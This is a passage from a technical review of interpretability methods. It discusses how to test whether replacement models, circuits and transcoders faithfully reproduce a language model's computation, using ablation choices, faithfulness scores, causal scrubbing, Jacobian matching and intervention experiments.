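Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a case of the second kind. They studied sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may be what the politician signed or the subject of a new clause. A comma would fit the first reading and "was" the second. In Pythia-70M, they looked for a small set of sparse-autoencoder features that accounts for the difference between the two logits. Their score is

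$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{m(\text{circuit}, x) - m(\text{all ablated}, x)}{m(\text{model}, x) - m(\text{all ablated}, x)}\right]$$

where *m* is the logit difference on text *x*. A set of 65 features scored 3.48. On this scale, the intact model is at 1 and the model with every feature ablated is at 0, so the 65 features are 2.48 away from the behaviour they should reproduce. Removing everything leaves a distance of only 1.

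Hanna and Mueller think their set lacks many features that push the other way. When they added more features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, which supports this explanation. It took many hundreds of features to get close to 1.

Averaging ratios can also inflate such a score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two texts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 on both. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the two ratios is 1,025%, because the second ratio divides by only 0.1.

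### Heads the model can do without

If deleting a head costs nothing, a substitution test can hardly fail. Suppose the loss is 3.000 with the head and 3.001 without it. A replacement with a loss of 3.001 seems nearly perfect, but it recovers 0% of the loss. Another with a loss of 2.999 recovers 200%. Differences this small are mostly noise, so neither percentage means anything. (A replacement can still fail by adding something large that the original head never added, as the wrong-category Python programs did.)

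Researchers had good reason to expect many such heads. In 2020, You, Sun and Iyyer trained translation models whose self-attention followed fixed patterns centred on nearby words, and these translated about as well as models with learned attention. By 2021, others were combining fixed and ordinary attention to save computation. When Hassid and colleagues fixed half the attention patterns in already trained models, BERT-base and DeBERTa-large improved slightly.

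This history is another reason to compare readable programs with fixed average patterns as well as with deletion. The extra comparison can considerably change how well the programs appear to perform. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.5 with a group of heads deleted, 3.2 with their average patterns, and 3.15 with readable programs. The programs recover 70% of the loss added by deletion, but only 25% of the loss added by using average patterns. The second figure measures the benefit of adjusting attention to the text.

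### Later layers that compensate

A head can also look dispensable because other parts of the model compensate when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate, and that some late MLPs normally suppress the most likely token. These effects occur even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might have trained them to work with missing parts.

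The compensation for a single head can be measured as its direct effect minus its total effect. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct word. The total effect is how far that logit falls when one ablates the head and lets the later layers respond. If the direct effect is 2 and the logit falls by only 0.5, later layers have made up the other 1.5.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this comparison to individual heads in several models, using resampling ablation. The Pythia-1B test covered a million tokens of the Pile. Many heads in later layers show some repair, though it is imperfect. Even heads in the last layer show it. No attention or MLP layer comes after them, so this repair must come from the final normalisation, which rescales the whole residual stream when one term is removed.

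Compensation by later layers distorts a substitution test in two ways. It makes the measured effect of deleting a head understate what the head does, and it may partly offset the errors of a bad replacement. Holding the later components at their original outputs isolates the replacement's direct effect, which shows how much the replacement itself gets right. Letting them respond shows how the model would actually behave. A replacement can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

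Another option is to ablate the backup as well, but this requires knowing which component it is. In GPT-2 small, the backup is known for one head, L10H7, the eighth head in the eleventh layer. L10H7 lowers the probability of words that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), L11H10 in the next layer has the same function and often compensates when L10H7 is missing. Once L10H7 has suppressed a word, the model no longer predicts it, so L11H10 has nothing to suppress. If L10H7 is removed, the prediction is still present at L11H10, which then suppresses it.

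### How errors add up

Small errors can add up along a text. With 99% agreement per token, match accuracy falls from about 82% over 20 tokens to about 60% over 50, again assuming that disagreements are independent. With 98.7% agreement, it is 52% over 50 tokens. Real disagreements probably cluster on difficult passages, which would make match accuracy higher than these estimates.

These figures apply only when both models read the same text at every step. When each model writes its own text, they read different text after the first token that differs. The continuations may then diverge in meaning or differ only in wording.

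Errors also add up across components. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose each of 100 replaced heads would cause a KL divergence of 0.0001 alone. If their errors point in unrelated directions, the cross terms cancel on average and the total is about 0.01. If all the errors push the logits the same way, the total change is 100 times that of one head, so the KL divergence is 10,000 times as large, or about 1. Testing heads one at a time can't distinguish these cases, so a claim about many heads needs a test that runs all the replacements together.

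Whether errors spread between replacements also depends on their input. Hayes and colleagues' programs read the text itself, so an error in one doesn't affect the others, whereas a transcoder reads the residual stream, so every earlier error affects its input.

### Error nodes

Some replacement models match the original exactly because researchers add the missing part back. They run the original on a prompt, subtract the replacement's output from the component's real output, and insert the difference as a constant, called an error node. When the toy head runs on "the cat sat", the original adds (1.33, 0.58, 0.75) at "sat" and the previous-token replacement adds (2, 0, 2). The error node is (−0.67, 0.58, −1.25), which brings the replacement's output back to the original's.

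With the error node included, any replacement would match the head's output exactly on the prompt. A replacement that always outputs zero would have an error node of (1.33, 0.58, 0.75), which is the head's whole output. A perfect match on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the replacement itself is accurate.

Error nodes are still useful for tracing how the readable parts affect a single prediction, since they keep the rest of the computation realistic. But their values are calculated for one prompt, so if someone changes a word or switches off a feature, the true error may change while the node stays the same. A study that uses error nodes should also report how the model performs without them and what share of the traced influence passes through them.

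### Faithfulness scores for circuits

Researchers have examined these problems most thoroughly for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. They test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which in effect replaces the whole model with the circuit, and checking whether the model still does the task. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness.

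Miller and colleagues retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about Mary and John with the correct name. Its discoverers had reported that it kept 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names when they used mean ablation on whole components at particular token positions. Other reasonable ablation methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised the score. Using resampling instead of the mean lowered it, as did ablating at every position.

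Scores also varied widely between prompts. For some, the circuit's logit difference was hundreds of times the model's. The circuit and the model therefore behave quite differently on many prompts, even though the average score is good.

Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a Tracr model that calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same for every text of a given length. The connection therefore seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier work had treated the zero-ablation result as correct, and by that standard three automatic search methods appeared to make mistakes. All three were perfect when measured against the resampling result.

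*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced a single score with three pass-or-fail tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. In the independence test, the full model's performance should be independent of its performance with the circuit removed. The minimality test adds random connections to the circuit and checks that every original connection matters more than most of the added ones.

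| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test doesn't show that a circuit is bad, because a circuit fails even if it scores only 0.001 below the model on every input. The test is also too lenient, since a circuit passes if it scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest.

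Shi and colleagues also found that the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and a fifth of those in the Mary-and-John circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

Random controls are just as important for learned replacements. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

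### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score that changes with the method could still be useful if it ranked candidates correctly. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of circuits of equal size. Equal size matters because a larger circuit would tend to preserve more behaviour anyway.

They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by its KL divergence from the intact model, using each type of ablation. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, always under resampling. For the task about years, they counted any later year as correct. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the circuit with the better KL score agreed with the intact model less often.

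Some of the candidates were published circuits in which Geng and colleagues had swapped between one component and three quarters of them for others. The rest came from four automatic search methods. For these, the table gives the share of misranked pairs on four language-model tasks, with the average loss of agreement in misranked pairs in brackets:

| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
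| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs. Under resampling, the score misranks far fewer, and when it picks the worse of two replacements, the difference is usually one or two percentage points. Some of these mistakes are probably unavoidable, because KL divergence and top answers measure different things and results from 100 prompts are somewhat noisy.

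Zero ablation did far more harm among the edited circuits. On the years task, it misranked 53% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit it ranked higher matched the correct answers 26 points less often than the other. Two other scores, one based on logits and one on probabilities, did not solve the problem.

The comparison between columns has a weakness because Geng and colleagues measured agreement under resampling, but only the first column's scores also use resampling. Miller and colleagues would say that zero ablation sets a different task, in which case a different ranking isn't necessarily wrong. The errors in the first column are therefore more convincing evidence.

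Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it is ablated. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the connection groups was enough.

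This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 random sets per pair, and the restored signals may have supplied information that a circuit couldn't compute itself. The 96% would be more informative if compared with how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking.

This problem should be small when only one attention head is replaced, because nearly all of the surrounding model stays intact. It should grow as more of the model is replaced.

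### Testing a specific hypothesis

The tests so far check whether a replacement works. In a more demanding kind of test, researchers start with a claim about what a component does and work out which changes should be harmless if the claim is true.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turned this into a general method. It starts with a hypothesis about what information each activation carries. If the hypothesis is right, replacing an activation with its value on any other text for which that information is the same should not change the model's behaviour.

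To test the claim that a head's output depends only on the previous token, one can replace its output at "sat" in "the cat sat" with its output at "slept" in "a cat slept", since "cat" is the previous token in both. If such replacements raise the loss across many texts, the head was passing on something else that the model uses. For a hypothesis with several steps, one works backwards from the output and picks a separate source text for each input to each step. The number of paths through the model grows exponentially with its depth, and Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the full method impractical.

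Redwood Research used this test to refine an account of induction in a small language model and another of how a transformer recognises balanced brackets. A vague hypothesis can easily pass, though. The claim that a head depends on the entire text always passes, because it allows no swaps between different texts. Any claim about a head the model doesn't need also passes. Repeating the test with randomly chosen donors helps, because the results support a hypothesis only if random swaps do damage that the permitted swaps don't.

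In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues designed a test for a precise claim about head L10H7. After "All's fair in love and", simple copying would favour another "love". They claim that the head attends to the earlier "love" because the model is about to predict it again (the QK part), and then lowers that word's logit (the OV part).

They then removed everything the head does apart from this. They kept its attention only to the few earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From what the head passed on, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it reads from, and they used averages for the rest. The score was

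$$1 - \frac{D_{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{only copy suppression kept})}{D_{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{whole head mean-ablated})}$$

On ordinary web text, the result was 76.9%. The test avoids several of the problems above by using ordinary text instead of a single task, comparing predictions through KL divergence, and keeping the head's constant output in the baseline. It is also relatively hard to pass by fitting, because the retained behaviour comes from the head's own weights.

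However, the 76.9% is a share of the change caused by removing the head, and L11H10 masks some of that change. It is also an average, so the remaining 23% could reflect small errors on all text or a separate function that the head performs on a few kinds of text.

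## When a replacement gives the right outputs by a different mechanism

A replacement can pass every substitution test and still produce its outputs by steps the original never takes. McDougall and colleagues reduced this risk in their test of copy suppression by using the attention head's own weights. Transcoders lack this protection because they have new weights, trained only to imitate the original.

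### How a transcoder imitates a layer

A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a layer's input-output map, usually that of an MLP. It reads the vector *x* that enters the layer and predicts the vector *y* that comes out. A common version is

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. A feature's input weights, a row of $W_{\text{in}}$, determine which inputs activate it. Its output weights, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, are what it adds to the prediction. Training minimises the squared error between $\hat{y}$ and *y*. Other versions drop TopK and penalise activity during training instead.

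A sparse autoencoder has a similar structure but takes *y* as input and reconstructs it, so it describes only what *y* contains. A transcoder also implies something about how the layer computes *y*. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that a transcoder can have readable features and low error yet compute *y* differently from the layer, and that the difference may show up only on unusual inputs.

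Olah notes that replacing one layer at a time limits how far the replacement's method can diverge from the original's. If two sorting programs had to match in memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same program. But a single layer still leaves some room for a different method.

### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each entry of its input. Two neurons per entry are enough, using the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

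$$y_i = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_i) + \operatorname{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

$$p \cdot \operatorname{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

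Here λ and *b* determine how closely an input has to resemble *p* to activate the feature. With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, the input *p* gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so the feature correctly outputs *p*. The input (1, 0, 0, …) gives ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, so the feature stays off. The ordinary features for the first three entries had shifted so that they no longer responded to *p*.

The original layer has no special treatment for *p*, so this feature describes the transcoder's training data, not the layer. The transcoder matches the layer at *p* but not at nearby inputs. For the input (1, 1, 0.7, 0, …), the layer returns the input unchanged. If the other features stay off, the transcoder returns (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0, …), because lowering one entry lowers the activation that all three outputs share.

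For such a feature to form, the input has to recur in the transcoder's training data, and training has to favour sparse activity. The transcoder needs only one feature to handle *p*, whereas the layer needs three active neurons. When Olah varied both conditions, their product determined whether the feature formed, so strong pressure for sparsity can make up for infrequent repetition.

To detect these features, Olah takes a feature's contribution along the direction of *p* and subtracts its largest contribution to any one of the three entries. A feature that outputs (1, 1, 1) scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. One that outputs (1, 0, 0) would score 0.58 − 1, but negative scores count as zero. This works only because Olah knows which input was repeated and that the layer hasn't memorised it. Language models do memorise some texts, so a feature for one of those texts may be faithful.

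### Matching slopes as well as outputs

At *p*, the layer and the transcoder give the same output but respond differently to small changes. The layer's Jacobian contains the rates at which its outputs change with its inputs, whereas the downstream Jacobian used earlier runs from a component's output to the logits. With λ = 1, the Jacobians for the first three entries are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

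Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences between these matrices to the training loss. Here that sum is 6. Calculating it in full would be very expensive for a large layer, so Olah multiplies both matrices by a random vector *v* and uses

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\,\|J_{\text{layer}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2\,\big]$$

which has the same minimum and is cheap to estimate. In the toy model, this removed the feature for *p*, although the features for the first three entries remained slightly distorted.

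Comparing Jacobians also avoids the problem that very different weights can compute the same function. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum with one term for each active neuron, the product of that neuron's output and input weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights.

A transcoder can still match the slopes without using the original mechanism. For example, the feature ReLU(100*x* − 99.99) has a slope of 100 at *x* = 1 but an activation of 0.01. A penalty on activation size barely affects such a feature, even though the feature changes the Jacobian a great deal. Olah found that a penalty closer to counting the active features helped significantly.

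Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Many researchers believe that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. If one feature uses 10 neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that copied all ten components would reproduce interference, so it is unclear how closely a faithful transcoder should match. Olah presents the note as preliminary and has tested the remedy only on this toy problem.

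### How much of the original trained transcoders recover

Checking whether a transcoder has found the correct features requires a model whose features are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained such a model on children's stories. It has five layers, and each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active at any token, so the MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. They trained a transcoder on the middle layer with 8,192 features and the same limit of eight, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly.

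The transcoder's normalised squared error was only 1%. But when Korznikov and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the closest one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 3.8% and a cosine similarity of 0.465.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that training a transcoder to imitate the layer's function prevents it from learning convenient but unfaithful features. The comparison with the autoencoder supports a weaker conclusion, since imitation helped but an error of 1% still left many output vectors far from the true ones. The average counts every neuron equally, so rare neurons that hardly affect the error may account for much of the gap. The detailed comparison also covers only one layer of a small model.

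Nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary language model, but one can still compare a replacement's Jacobian with that of the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this for open-source transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. For a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from what they call neuron features, whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron in the original layer. These features alone also gave a similarity of about 0.3, while all the others together gave about 0.05.

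Across 13 transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the features but made up a large share of late-layer activity, often over half. They were also more stable across training runs than other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about a million features twice, from different random starts. Only about 22,000 features had a close match in the second run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In narrower transcoders, more than half of the stable features were neuron features.

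The other features may score low because they are artefacts of imitation, or because the comparison suits features that copy single neurons. The layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron will match part of it. A feature that combines many neurons to detect one concept might be real and still match poorly, for the reason Olah gives. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that transcoders often have features for specific two-word phrases for which no single neuron exists, although they are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases. They measured only the response to very small changes, not to larger interventions.

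They also found that a replacement can work less well even if it imitates the layer's output more closely. Keeping only the most active original neurons and adding a trained linear correction gave a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but a much larger squared error on the layer's output. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the correction partly on KL divergence, while transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the layer's output.

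### Turning two steps into one

A cross-layer transcoder replaces several MLPs at once. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. This avoids representing the same feature repeatedly when consecutive layers strengthen it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows that this design also lets a transcoder rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step ones.

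The demonstration uses a hand-built network with two MLPs. Its inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. In logical notation, this is (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). The first MLP computes

$$e = \operatorname{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \operatorname{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \operatorname{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \operatorname{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

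and the second combines the results:

$$i = \operatorname{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. Each pair that differs adds 1 to the sum, so *i* is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features activated. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote *i* directly. The other four detected pairs that did not differ. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each MLP, the second transcoder read *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the original second MLP does.

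Training encourages the shortcut because the sparsity penalty applies mainly to active features. Once a feature is active, it can write to more layers with little or no extra penalty. Some versions also penalise the length of a feature's output weights, measured across all layers together. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of four layers then adds a penalty of √4 = 2, while using four separate features would add 4. Penalising each layer's weights separately would remove this advantage. The researchers suggested this without testing it, but someone else tried it informally on a Qwen 3 model and found little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

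A table of 16 inputs is easy to memorise, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so the researchers looked for signs of the same bias in real models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the separate transcoders were about equally active in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder accounted for almost all the influence on the top prediction, while with separate transcoders the influence was spread evenly over the layers. The two Gemma transcoders came from different projects, so they may differ in other ways.

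The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of one prediction. Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a standard software licence. The separate transcoders show two general groups of features contributing to this prediction, one for forms of "sell" and one for present-tense verbs in a list. The cross-layer transcoder shows early features for individual tokens leading almost directly to the answer, as if the model had memorised the licence.

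When the researchers steered Gemma against the present-tense features, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on a licence they had invented, so the features probably aren't specific to the memorised text. This is better evidence than the diagrams because the effect appears in Gemma's own predictions. But the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account could still be correct, and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of using separate transcoders. They call the evidence from real models preliminary.

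Shabalin and Piotrowski add some indirect support. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to other layers tended to be less like any original neuron, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93. This doesn't settle the question, because a feature that really combined several layers might also look unlike any one neuron.

### Simplified attention heads on unfamiliar inputs

All of these transcoders replace MLPs. In an earlier study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a replacement for an attention head that works on familiar inputs also works on harder ones. They trained a small transformer to predict closing brackets in correctly nested strings, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The single head in the model's second attention layer usually finds the most recent bracket that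 is still open.

They simplified this head in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most on 1,000 training strings.
- **Clusters.** They grouped the keys and queries and replaced each with the centre of its group.
- **One-hot attention.** They put all the weight on the token with the highest score. Unlike the other two, this method doesn't depend on sample data.

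On new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to match the original's predictions almost 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified versions with fewer dimensions or clusters often disagreed with it. Researchers relying on those versions would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

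One-hot attention remained faithful on new arrangements and failed only on strings with deeper nesting. On those strings, the original model was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. This higher accuracy makes the simplified model a worse description of the original, because it doesn't reproduce some of the original's errors.

Friedman and colleagues think the strongest directions mainly capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. That information is often enough on familiar strings, but the original model also uses weaker directions that matter in harder cases. Including harder strings in the sample might help, though a method that keeps the directions with the most variation can still discard a weak one that the model needs.

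They also tested four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java, then simplified one head at a time by reducing the dimensions of its keys and queries. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The differences were largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier. For repeated names, simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on unfamiliar languages. Agreement did not noticeably fall on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

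### Algorithms that agree on every input

Results like these suggest defining a faithful replacement as one that also matches the original on unfamiliar inputs. A critic of the Boolean example took this view, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about such inputs. The critic asked for inputs on which the transcoder would give the wrong answer. Inputs other than 1 and −1 would be a natural choice. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, the original returns 0.5, but a lookup table for the 16 original inputs might not.

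One of the researchers replied that two algorithms can agree on every input and still differ. To multiply 14 by 12, one program can add 14 twelve times, while another can use long multiplication, adding 2 × 14 = 28 to 10 × 14 = 140. Both return 168, and they agree on every other pair of whole numbers. In Pylyshyn's terms, they are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

Which view is more useful depends on what the replacement is for. The other multiplication program works just as well for predicting outputs. But a replacement whose outputs are always right could still mislead someone who wants to edit an intermediate step or find out whether a model used a particular fact.

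Testing on unfamiliar inputs is still worthwhile because it is relatively simple and exposed failures that didn't appear on familiar inputs. But a replacement that passes one such test may fail another, as one-hot attention did, and researchers can't test a language model on every kind of text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to any criterion that depends only on behaviour. Their paper is mainly about a method that describes internal vectors in English, but they apply the same argument to cross-layer transcoders. If two mechanisms give the same outputs in every test, they count as equally faithful under such a criterion, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original. Testing more inputs may reveal a difference, but it can't distinguish mechanisms that agree on all inputs.

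Cognitive scientists face the same problem when they use language models to study human thinking, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends ablations and causal interventions as a further test.

### Changing the intermediate steps

The two multiplication programs respond differently when someone changes a number partway through. In the repeated-addition program, raising the running total by 1 always raises the answer by 1. When long multiplication computes 14 × 12, it multiplies 14 by 1 to get 14, then shifts that result one place to the left. Raising the 14 to 15 before the shift raises the answer by 10, from 168 to 178.

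*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a similar example of a machine with two internal binary variables, only one of which is visible as output. A table can reproduce the machine's outputs without the second variable. Comparing outputs would not distinguish the table from the machine, but intervening on the hidden variable would.

The same kind of test would expose the shortcut in the Boolean network. With *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, both *e* and *g* are 1, so *i* is 1. Setting *e* to 0 after the first MLP changes the original network's output to ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. A replacement that computes *i* directly from the four inputs would still output 1. Breaking the connection between the two MLPs also tests whether the computation really has two steps. If both layers were only strengthening the same feature, the behaviour should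 largely survive, but in the Boolean network it does not.

For attention heads, one could test the copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted. On the string 7 3 9, the program follows 7 with 3 because its first head stored "7" at the position of the 3. If someone swapped this stored value with the one at the 9, the program would copy 9 instead. A trained transformer that used the same steps should also switch to 9 when someone swaps the corresponding outputs of its first head. A Python function that repeats the string can't be used to predict the effect of this swap, because it has no corresponding stored values.

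One head's attention depended on an earlier head's information about Zambia. The Python programs of Hayes and colleagues would fail a related test on heads like this. If someone changed the earlier head's information but not the text, the real head's attention should shift, but the program's pattern would stay the same. VPD's intervention instead removes supposedly unneeded parts in damaging combinations.

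Researchers usually need a replacement model to choose what to change in a real language model. Šekrst and Geld discuss a test in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using a cross-layer transcoder, the researchers found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas feature and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

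Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best available kind of test because the result comes from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. The test still depends partly on the transcoder, because it uses the transcoder's features and the original model may organise the same information differently.

A successful intervention can also fit several descriptions of a feature. If a feature is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso, it might represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Activating it for a question about Dallas doesn't distinguish these possibilities. That would require cases where their predictions differ, such as a question about a small town in Texas.

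A failed intervention is not always evidence against the replacement because, as with ablation, later layers may compensate or the model may end up in an unnatural state. If random changes of the same size disrupt the answer just as much, the result is weak evidence about the proposed step.
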